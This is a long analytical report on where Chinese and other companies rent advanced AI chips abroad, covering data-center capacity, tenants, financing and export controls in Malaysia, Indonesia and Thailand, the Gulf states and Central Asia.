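Estimates of Singapore's operating capacity range from about 1 gigawatt (Cushman & Wakefield) to 1.46 (BMI) and nearly 2 (Goldman Sachs), so whether Johor has overtaken it depends on the estimate. Singapore has kept the premium business. Small customers pay $300 to $450 a month per kilowatt, the highest rate in the region, and multinational companies keep their regional headquarters there. *Malaysia's data centre pipeline beats its neighbours* (Gupta, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects this division of labor to last, with Singapore keeping its premium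 status while its tighter green rules shift scale and new projects to Malaysia. Chinese customers have often used Singapore to register a subsidiary or sign a contract for machines located elsewhere.

Malaysia's largest data-center operators include DayOne, a spin-off of the Chinese company GDS, and Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American private-equity firm Bain Capital. The local conglomerate YTL is building a campus that should eventually reach 605 megawatts. The government has tried to attract the industry with tax breaks, including a 5% corporate tax rate for up to 15 years for qualifying companies in the special economic zone Johor shares with Singapore. From 2021 to mid-2026 it approved data-center investments of 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion), according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). In the first half of 2026, data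 centers and cloud services made up nearly 44% of the investment it approved.

Malaysia has approved far more data-center capacity than it uses. By March 2026 Tenaga had approved connections for 59 data centers with a maximum demand of 8.3 gigawatts. It had connected 36 of them, with a combined maximum demand of 4.5 gigawatts, and their actual load was 1.054 gigawatts. Figures for Malaysia's capacity can therefore range from about 1 to 8 gigawatts, depending on which of these they measure. Huxiu argues that a new data center normally takes six months to a year to fill with working servers, and half of the connected capacity had received power only since the second half of 2025, so the low load doesn't necessarily indicate a bubble. The share of connected capacity in use had also risen from 17% to 23% in a year, and Johor had almost no space left to lease, with a vacancy rate of 0.7%.

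Malaysia's government has become more selective about data centers as the strain on the grid has grown. It projects that they will use 31% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity by 2035, up from 4% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center growth to drive power investment, says Moody's* (2026). Besides the demand on power stations, substations and transmission lines in the busiest areas are also running out of capacity, and major grid projects take five to ten years. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) cites BMI as saying that operators must now show they have their own power and water supplies before they can connect.

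**Thailand.** Bangkok had only 134 megawatts in operation in mid-2026, but developers were building more than six times that amount, and construction had grown by 148% in half a year. Foo says strong demand and supportive government policies drove the growth in both Thailand and Malaysia. Bridge also operates in Thailand. In September 2025 the consultancy DC Byte found that Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in the region's five main growth markets. By mid-2026 Cushman & Wakefield put Malaysia's share of all Southeast Asian construction at 44%. The two firms measure different things, but Thailand's growth probably explains much of the drop.

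**Indonesia.** Jakarta is a smaller hub than Johor, but its capacity under construction more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Its best-documented Chinese tenant is INF Tech.

### The tenants

ByteDance is probably the most important Chinese customer in the region. Bridge opened a facility for it in Malaysia in 2022, and ByteDance is also the anchor tenant (the large customer whose commitment makes a project possible) of a newer Bridge project in Johor. Huxiu reports that the Johor project has a planned investment of 11.5 billion ringgit (about $2.7 billion) and room for some 36,000 B200 chips, about 16 times as many chips as INF uses in Jakarta.

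Alibaba rents in the region too, but it also runs data centers under its own name. In June 2026 it opened two in Johor, which Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) describes as the company's largest presence in Southeast Asia. Under the headquarters test, Alibaba would need a license from BIS to install new B200s there. Much of what a cloud company sells, such as storage, databases and web hosting, needs no advanced AI chips. A Chinese data center in Malaysia is therefore poor evidence that its owner has restricted hardware there.

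American companies use the same cluster. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle have together put $23.3 billion into Malaysia, according to Mallesons. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimated that the big US cloud companies could move about 36% of their overseas capacity back to the United States, which would affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. These estimates imply that US companies account for roughly 28% of the planned capacity.

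Local demand is harder to measure. DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* lists robust prospects for local AI demand among the reasons investors came, but those prospects don't show how much capacity local customers use. Banks and other companies in Singapore can use data centers in Johor almost as if they were in Singapore, because the network delay is so short.

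### How much of it is Chinese?

Joe Gao, a board member of an investment firm that specializes in Chinese AI companies, told The Star that Chinese companies were "the primary clients" of data centers in Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia. Gao's firm has an interest in the trade, and nobody publishes the records needed to check his claim. Two groups have tried to quantify Chinese use of these data centers.

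The New York Times examined 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, using investment filings, trade records and industry research data. According to Faisal's summary, the newspaper found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, about a third.

This count gives a small building the same weight as an enormous campus. It also combines owners and customers, although the headquarters test treated them very differently. As Faisal describes the test, it depends on the company that built the data center, so a building with no Chinese tenant could count because its builder serves Chinese customers elsewhere. But a Chinese tenant that signs through a local company, as the developer in the hard-drive case did, could easily be missed. The words "at least" suggest that the newspaper was more worried about missing cases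 than about including too many.

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, measures capacity instead of buildings and estimates that 32% of operating capacity in the same four countries has a known Chinese owner or tenant. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which means that an analyst with access to industry data could not identify the tenants of about 31% of capacity. In Malaysia and Thailand, the Chinese share is above 45%.

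The 32% is close to the newspaper's 29 of 85, but the agreement may be partly luck, since only one of the methods weights data centers by size. Both probably also use some of the same industry data. The public evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate than one-third to somewhat under two-thirds. That range covers all kinds of computing, and neither study counted advanced AI chips.

Rented chips matter more to China than their share of data-center capacity would indicate. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and reports that two-thirds of the rented part comes from Southeast Asia. Together these figures would mean that the region supplies about 15% of all the computing power available to Chinese companies. The share is far smaller in megawatts, since the four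 places in the table have roughly 2.7 gigawatts in operation, and a third of that is less than 4% of China's domestic capacity. Both percentages can be roughly right if the rented buildings hold a high concentration of Nvidia's best chips while many data centers in China use older hardware or host ordinary websites.

### Who pays for the buildings

In the United States, companies that use data centers often build their own. Self-built data centers make up 48% of operating capacity there, according to Garcia Herrero, and their owners fund them with cash flow, bonds and private credit. In Southeast Asia, self-built data centers make up 16% of operating capacity. Landlords own the other 84% and borrow mainly from banks.

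Landlords have to pay for land, construction and electrical equipment long before they collect any rent, and a signed lease with a large company shows a bank how its loan will be repaid. Space for AI servers in the region rents for $200 to $250 per kilowatt each month, so a single tenant that takes 100 megawatts owes $240 million to $300 million a year. Leases on whole buildings can run for more than ten years, according to Huxiu, compared with the five to seven years that Tan reports for contracts on computing power. The landlord can borrow against the future rent to build, then use the finished building to raise money for the next one.

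Whether a data-center loan is repaid depends heavily on the tenant. Knight Frank reports that investors now treat a tenant's creditworthiness as a critical measure and worry about what happens if the tenant leaves. It considers that risk greatest in secondary locations and in buildings with little backup equipment. Parts of Johor fit both descriptions fairly well. An expert interviewed by Goldman Sachs said that big Chinese customers bargain harder over price than Western ones, and will accept fewer backup power supplies, or do without diesel generators, to get a lower rent. A building designed for such a customer may be hard to rent to anyone else, because a training run can restart from its last checkpoint after a power cut but a bank's payment system cannot.

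Since 2023, data centers in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. Garcia Herrero finds that Southeast Asian banks provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Chinese and Southeast Asian banks are relatively exposed to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources. Identifiable loans to these projects total only $3.6 billion, a small figure that Garcia Herrero attributes to scarce data.

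Banks can also lend to the tenant. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia. That is 64% of the loan, which implies a total of about $29.5 billion. If this loan is counted, China's banks have far more at stake in the region than you would expect from their 12% share of loans to landlords.

According to Faisal's summary of the New York Times investigation, US investors such as banks, hedge funds and managers of state pension money had also put almost $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, equip or run the region's data centers by the end of September 2026. This total includes investments in equipment suppliers even if most of their business lies elsewhere, so it is not the amount spent on the 29 data centers. The investments were legal, and some of the companies openly advertised their Chinese partnerships.

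Bridge is the clearest example of how mixed this ownership can be. Bain helped set it up in 2017, and its backers include California's public employees' pension fund. In 2025 it obtained about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup. Garcia Herrero nonetheless classes Bridge as a China-linked operator, mainly because of ByteDance, and Huxiu calls it the overseas arm of a Chinese data-center company. Bridge and DayOne together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, so any estimate of the Chinese share depends heavily on how these two are classified. By November 2026 Bain was looking for a buyer for at least 40% of Bridge, according to The Straits Times' *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake in Bain’s Singapore-based Bridge* (2026).

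### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. At the price of INF's racks, that sum would buy more than 100,000 chips. According to C4ADS's September 2026 study, which cites Bloomberg and the New York Times, Megaspeed is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia and is already under US scrutiny.

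Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer and financial backer, according to Faisal's summary of the Times's reporting. Renting to Alibaba was lawful at the time, so the harder questions are about how Megaspeed was able to buy the chips.

One open question is who owns Megaspeed. The headquarters test applied to its purchases if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. C4ADS traced what it calls a web of ultimate beneficial owners that "may have ties" to China, but even confirmed ties between individual owners and China would not show that Megaspeed's parent had its headquarters there.

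BIS could also ask whether Megaspeed bought the chips "for" Alibaba, a question the INF deal also raised. A customer that finances the purchase and uses most of the machines looks more like a buyer than an ordinary tenant does. Neither C4ADS's summary nor Faisal's account describes the contracts that would settle the question.

The most serious possibility is that some of the chips went on to China. C4ADS lists Megaspeed's ownership among three pathways by which restricted chips likely reach Chinese end users, but its summary does not link the company to any of the 50 diverted shipments C4ADS found. Those shipments were worth about a third of 1% of Megaspeed's imports. Faisal also calls Megaspeed "linked to Chinese intelligence" without describing the link, so the claim is too vague to rely on. Nvidia has removed Megaspeed from its network of cloud partners, where the company was still listed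 in November 2026. A supplier can drop a partner because of risk alone, so the removal does not prove that Megaspeed broke the law.

The remaining pathway C4ADS describes is through universities. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. Even if the true number of diverted chips were a hundred times what C4ADS found, they would be worth much less than Megaspeed's imports.

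### Malaysia's permit rule

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or to move them through the country on their way to another, which is called trans-shipment (The Star, *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, 2025). The rule came amid pressure from Washington to keep Chinese companies from getting controlled chips through the region.

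Malaysia had its own reasons to require a permit for chips that leave the country. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, a study for the Singapore research institute ISEAS, argues that American controls increasingly make host countries and operators responsible for what happens to chips after a sale. That exposes Malaysia to scandals over trans-shipment and possibly to trade penalties. Malaysia also hosts American and Chinese data centers and wants to keep both. The permit lets it address smuggling without turning away any tenant.

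The permits would make it riskier to ship servers through Malaysia to Shenzhen. They would not have stopped the engineers with the suitcases, whose employer used chips that never left a Malaysian data center. If anything, the permits would leave more chips available to rent in Malaysia.

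## Can the Gulf states serve the same users?

Before November 2026, a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license and then choose its own tenants. A company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh had to get a license first, and the largest licenses followed talks between governments. On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company's limit is about 15 times the number of chips INF Tech rents in Jakarta.

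The approvals were part of a larger bargain that took shape around President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, and got access to Nvidia chips and other US technology in return, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador credited "sustained engagement between both governments". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy" and treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent.

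### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so G42's choice of tenants is hard to separate from the country's foreign policy.

G42 leads the UAE-US AI Campus, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States. Johor had 872 megawatts in operation in 2025, less than a fifth of the campus's planned capacity. The first phase in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

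Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that Khazna, G42's data-center company, had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts by early December 2026. They were not yet serving customers. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before regular operation. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a separate 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

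G42's 2025 license for 35,000 chips would not fill even the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts. INF's racks hold about 550 chips per megawatt, and Humain's latest plan implies about 320. At those densities, 35,000 chips would need between 64 and 109 megawatts, so the remaining capacity would have to hold chips imported under other approvals. The full campus would need well over a million chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the US had eased controls on the UAE, which may have made the original limit less important. The limit is also only a maximum on purchases, and neither government appears to have published how many chips have arrived.

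Microsoft is the exception, with its own data centers in the UAE. Varma notes in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that Microsoft said in 2024 it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, into the country and held licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The number of new chips would be much smaller than 60,400, because Microsoft planned to ship GB300s, each of which does the work of several A100s.

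G42 and its partners have described the campus's customers only in broad terms. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. According to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the promoters also claim that the campus will reach nearly half the world's population with little network delay. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible UAE export.

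Exporting AI services could mean renting out chips or selling access to a model that G42 or OpenAI runs. A Chinese developer that wants to train its own model needs the chips, and access to someone else's finished model would not replace them.

Power is another limit. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

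### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The oil company Aramco holds 49% of it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, as the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported.

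Much less is under construction. MEED, a trade publication on Middle East projects, covered three of Humain's sites that autumn, in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The table lists them with the Emirati sites.

| Site | First stage | Status | Possible later size |
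|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 200 megawatts | Commissioning, December 2026 | 5 gigawatts |
| Ajman, UAE | 100 megawatts | Near handover, December 2026 | Not announced |
| Oxagon, Saudi Red Sea coast | 100 megawatts | Construction begun by September 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 megawatts | Out to tender, October 2026 | 200 megawatts |
| Humain's largest campus | Not announced | Infrastructure contractor chosen by September 2026 | 6 gigawatts |

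In October 2026 Humain announced that it would add up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia hardware, or about 27,000 chips according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Humain planned to start installing Blackwell Ultra before the end of the year and to add Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. Blackwell Ultra is the generation that includes the GB300. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That leaves 34 megawatts, or about 11,000 chips, for everyone else.

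Humain is also borrowing to build far more power capacity than the chips it is financing will use. On November 8 it signed for two loans from a state infrastructure fund. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that will use about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could supply 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. Nexithon Technologies reads this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. That may be true for American customers, but access to chips would still be the obstacle for restricted users.

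Qatar started later, and the November 2025 approvals covered no Qatari company. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. The telecoms company Ooredoo, together with Nvidia and Nokia, followed in 2026 with a multibillion-dollar computing platform. Ooredoo already profits from a Chinese tenant, INF, through Indosat, but those chips are in Indonesia, where they needed no license.

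### What the licenses require

*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. The detailed terms are not public, which is normal for export licenses.

Physical security presumably means controlling who can enter the building and proving that no chip has left it. Reporting presumably includes regular counts of the hardware. The public does not know how often BIS inspects, or what happens to the remaining deliveries if a count shows that chips are missing.

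The license terms on customers matter most here, and they are the hardest to infer. A license could forbid Chinese tenants, cap the computing power available to them, or only require the operator to report their names. BIS put this kind of reporting requirement on H200s bound for China. But, as Tan notes, BIS had historically not used licenses to restrict remote access at data centers abroad, so it isn't safe to assume that the Gulf licenses do.

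The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China suggests stricter terms for both equipment and tenants, but how strict depends on what counts as a tie. The promise could rule out joint research and Huawei servers but still allow a Chinese company to rent machines by the hour. Saudi Arabia may have promised something different. Microsoft's investment in G42 came with a binding security agreement backed by the US and Emirati governments, but the full text is not public.

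### Have Chinese companies rented there?

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI developers were looking for Rubin capacity in the Middle East. They must have been asking about future deliveries, since Humain did not expect its first Rubin systems until 2027.

As of early December 2026, the search for capacity in the Gulf had not led to any publicly known contract comparable to INF's in Jakarta, or to any publicly known training run. Some deals may well have stayed secret, as the Malaysian rental behind the hard-drive trip did for months. But a large Chinese cluster would be harder to hide in a country where a few state-backed companies, all dependent on US licenses, receive most of the chips.

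Something other than distance keeps Chinese developers away from Gulf data centers. A signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Abu Dhabi and back, about 20 more than to Jakarta and back. This delay makes no difference to a training run.

Chinese cloud companies already have data centers in the Gulf. Alibaba has operated one in Dubai since 2016, and Huawei opened a group of them in Riyadh in 2023. The headquarters test limits which chips they can install there, as it does in Johor. They could offer Chinese-made AI chips instead of Nvidia's, but developers in China can get those at home.

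G42 once seemed more likely to give Chinese companies access to restricted chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. The next month Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its links to Chinese companies, including Huawei. In February 2024 Peng Xiao said G42 had also sold its Chinese investments.

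Peng had an interest in reassuring Washington, so his word alone is not enough. But G42's incentives now support what he said. It is building a campus that is worthless without American chips, and it could lose the next license over one undisclosed Chinese tenant. An Indonesian telecoms company that had already received its racks had much less to lose.

### Drone strikes on data centers

The Gulf states long advertised themselves as safe places to invest. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. Early on March 1, drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers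 in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports disruptions to banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again. AWS did not confirm a direct hit that time, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

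Half a year later, AWS had still not recovered. It divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently. In September it said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region, with damage in several zones, was effectively offline. Most customers had moved to AWS regions elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

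A company that rents chips for training would probably lose less data than a bank, because it sends a copy of its training data and can store checkpoints in another country. The chips are harder to replace, since a Gulf operator would need more hardware from the United States, possibly under a new license.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. In March they also declared that sites linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the data centers serve its military as well as civilians.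 Whether or not Washington is to blame, the partnership that brings G42 its chips also gives Iran a reason to attack them.

In response, Emirati officials now expect to spread everything after the campus's first phase over several sites and are considering underground halls, air defenses and more backup power, The Straits Times reports. Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how long it would take. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

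Saudi Arabia is also exposed to attack. In September, *New Attacks in Hormuz and Saudi Test Nerves* (Ghobari and Abdallah, 2026) reported new strikes on the kingdom after an attack on one of its oil pipelines. MEED reported that by December the owner of Kingdom Centre, a Riyadh skyscraper, was ordering repairs after a strike by Yemen's Houthi movement.

War insurance premiums in the Gulf have risen to 20 times their old level, according to Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. The increase falls mainly on new projects and renewals, because insurers already had about $50 billion of such policies in force across the Middle East at the old prices. Amazon lost a reported $150 million, partly through credits to its customers, and insurance would not cover it, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. Amazon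 can absorb that loss, but a smaller operator with bank loans to repay might not be able to.

Investors have nonetheless stayed. Investors interviewed in March for Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected Europe to gain some business as companies spread out their data, but they also expected the UAE to remain active. By September, according to Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals*, negotiators were paying closer attention to force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from a contract when an event such as war intervenes. Such a clause may determine whether a tenant gets its prepaid rent back after a military strike.

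### Who could use a Gulf data center?

American companies can use the Gulf most easily. They are partners in the Abu Dhabi campus, they hold licenses of their own, and one of them has reserved more than half of Humain's latest expansion. They could also rent or build at home, so the Gulf offers them extra power and a base near customers in the Middle East and South Asia. The war gives them a good reason to keep copies of anything important outside the Gulf.

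Gulf governments and companies are the other intended users. The licenses went to state-backed firms, and Ellison's description of Stargate UAE puts Emirati agencies and businesses first. A private Saudi or Emirati start-up will probably have to rent from one of these firms, because getting its own license would be slow and uncertain.

For Chinese companies, the Gulf is a poor replacement for Southeast Asia. The two main operators depend on Washington for every new generation of chips, and the UAE has promised to cut AI ties with China. Since November 19, 2026, large-scale rentals to Chinese companies have also needed a US license. Even if Humain gave Chinese tenants all 34 megawatts that its American customer has not taken, they would get about 11,000 chips, compared with the roughly 36,000 that ByteDance's project in Johor has room for. A small or disguised tenancy is possible, and the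 developers who sought Rubin capacity may yet find some, but nothing public suggests that the Gulf could take over the work Chinese companies do in Malaysia.

Companies from most other countries face fewer obstacles. In October 2026, Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the development that includes Oxagon, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius rents computing power to other companies. If it does so from Neom, Humain may know only that Nebius is its tenant, and Nebius will be largely responsible for checking who uses the chips.

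## Can Central Asia serve the same users?

In late 2026 Kazakhstan had about 900 advanced AI chips in operation, all in two national supercomputers. INF Tech alone rents more than twice as many in Jakarta, and its chips are newer. Kazakhstan is also building three data centers with a planned capacity of 304 megawatts, compared with the 395 megawatts under construction in Jakarta in mid-2026. None of the three is due to open before the second quarter of 2027. The other Central Asian countries have announced much less.

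### Two supercomputers

The larger machine, Alem.Cloud in Astana, has 496 Nvidia H200s, according to *National Supercomputer* by NITEC, the state company that runs it. Presight, part of the Emirati group G42, helped design it, according to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*. Every buyer in Kazakhstan needs a US license for such chips, so the H200s were presumably imported under one.

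Kazakhtelecom, the national telecoms company, owns the other machine, AI-Farabium, which dates from 2025 and also uses H200s. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists 57,600 processor cores for AI-Farabium. That is exactly the number in 50 servers with eight H200s each, or 400 chips in total. A server of this kind draws about 10 kilowatts, so the two supercomputers together need little more than one megawatt.

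A third supercomputer is late. Forbes Kazakhstan reported in June 2026 that it would start operating in October, but on October 23 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said it was still being prepared for launch, according to the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Two weeks later, ministers were still reviewing its progress.

### Data Center Valley

The government's main project is Data Center Valley, a campus near the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz in the northeast. The Astana Times's *Kazakhstan's Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029* (2026) describes the state of construction on November 6. The table also lists two smaller projects elsewhere in the country.

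| Project | Planned capacity (megawatts) | Stage in November 2026 | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Valley, first facility | 68 | Laying foundations | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Data Center Valley, Firebird facility | 164 | Excavation 70% complete | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Data Center Valley, third facility | 72 | Planned | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Freedom Holding, first stage | About 4 | Planned | Second quarter of 2027 |
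| Gcore and TengriAI | Up to 100 | Memorandum only | In phases, 2027 to 2029 |

The first opening date, the end of June, looks optimistic. In August the government expected to finish the main buildings by the end of 2026, according to The Times Of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley*, but in November crews were still laying foundations. That would leave them less than eight months in a region with hard winters, while the fastest builders in Johor need 8 to 12 months for a campus. The planned size of the first facility has also changed, from 125 megawatts to 50 and then to 68.

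For a second phase, the government has preliminary agreements for 480 megawatts with Firebird, the cloud-gaming company Boosteroid and Gaw Capital, a Hong Kong property investor. It is negotiating over another 240 megawatts with three other companies, including China Energy.

Firebird, a US company that builds AI data centers, is the most important foreign partner. In June 2026 it signed agreements with Kazakhstan that the government valued at $10 billion. The plan is for a cluster of 100,000 chips, including Nvidia's GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*. *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026) values the deal at "up to" that sum. The two agreements the government lists are Firebird's cooperation agreement with Kazakhstan's AI ministry and its binding term sheet with Kazakhtelecom, although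 the government's headline also presents Nvidia as a signatory.

Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support* reports that, under the plan, Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary will finance the computing equipment, while Kazakhtelecom will provide power, cooling and network connections. The foreign partner would therefore pay for the expensive part. At the price Indosat paid for INF's racks, 100,000 chips would cost about $4.3 billion.

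An earlier deal shows how much such totals can shrink. In November 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia, the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding and the government signed a memorandum of understanding for up to $2 billion of AI chips. *Commercial Deal Zone Announcements* (2025), a US government list, includes it among that month's deals. A year later, Freedom was planning a first stage of about 4 megawatts, according to *Freedom Holding Corp. Тимура Турлова*, a promotional article on PrimaMedia.ru. Judging by the racks in Jakarta, 4 megawatts would run about 2,200 chips, which would cost under $100 million, less than a twentieth of the announced sum. Freedom hopes to reach about 50 megawatts in total by the end of the year the first stage opens.

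### Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan

The same American list has no chip deal for any other Central Asian country. Uzbekistan's entries are for aircraft and farm machinery, and Kyrgyzstan's are for railways and banking. Uzbekistan has offered large foreign investors in data centers long tax exemptions, mainly in its western region of Karakalpakstan, but these don't secure chips that need an American license. Tajikistan is planning a special economic zone for AI, which the US search company Perplexity has joined to sell its services, give students subscriptions and look for customers. Perplexity has announced no data center there.

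For now, Central Asia buys computing power from the hubs it hopes to compete with. Gcore and TengriAI say in a press release, *Gcore and TengriAI to explore 100 MW AI data center in Kazakhstan* (APA-OTS, 2026), that organizations in the region depend on capacity in Europe, the Gulf or East Asia. The companies want to sell them an alternative, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but the region's five countries have about 900 chips between them, which suggests the companies are right.

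### Coal, cables and licenses

Kazakhstan's best argument for hosting data centers is energy. Ekibastuz has a vast coalfield and large power stations, and the government says 300 megawatts and plenty of land are already available for Data Center Valley. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, describes the project as turning Ekibastuz coal into digital exports. Being next to the power stations gives the site an advantage over Kazakhstan's southern cities, which depend on long transmission lines from the north. But the 215-megawatt substation bought for the campus could not supply all three of the first data centers at full load, and the second phase will also need new power capacity.

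Ekibastuz is also reasonably located for Chinese customers. It is about 4,400 kilometers from Shanghai, the same distance as Jakarta, and much closer to Beijing than Jakarta is. Distance makes little difference for a training run, though.

European customers are harder to reach. *Can Kazakhstan really be Europe's AI factory?* (Liang and Chen, 2026) considers whether the country could supply computing power to Europe, which wants alternatives to capacity concentrated in the United States and Asia. Frankfurt is about 4,500 kilometers from Ekibastuz, but the direct route crosses Russia. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and much of its international internet traffic passes through Russia or China. A European bank might not want its data to take either route. A planned cable under the Caspian Sea to Azerbaijan would provide another route west, and the Kazakh sovereign wealth fund hoped to finish it in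 2026.

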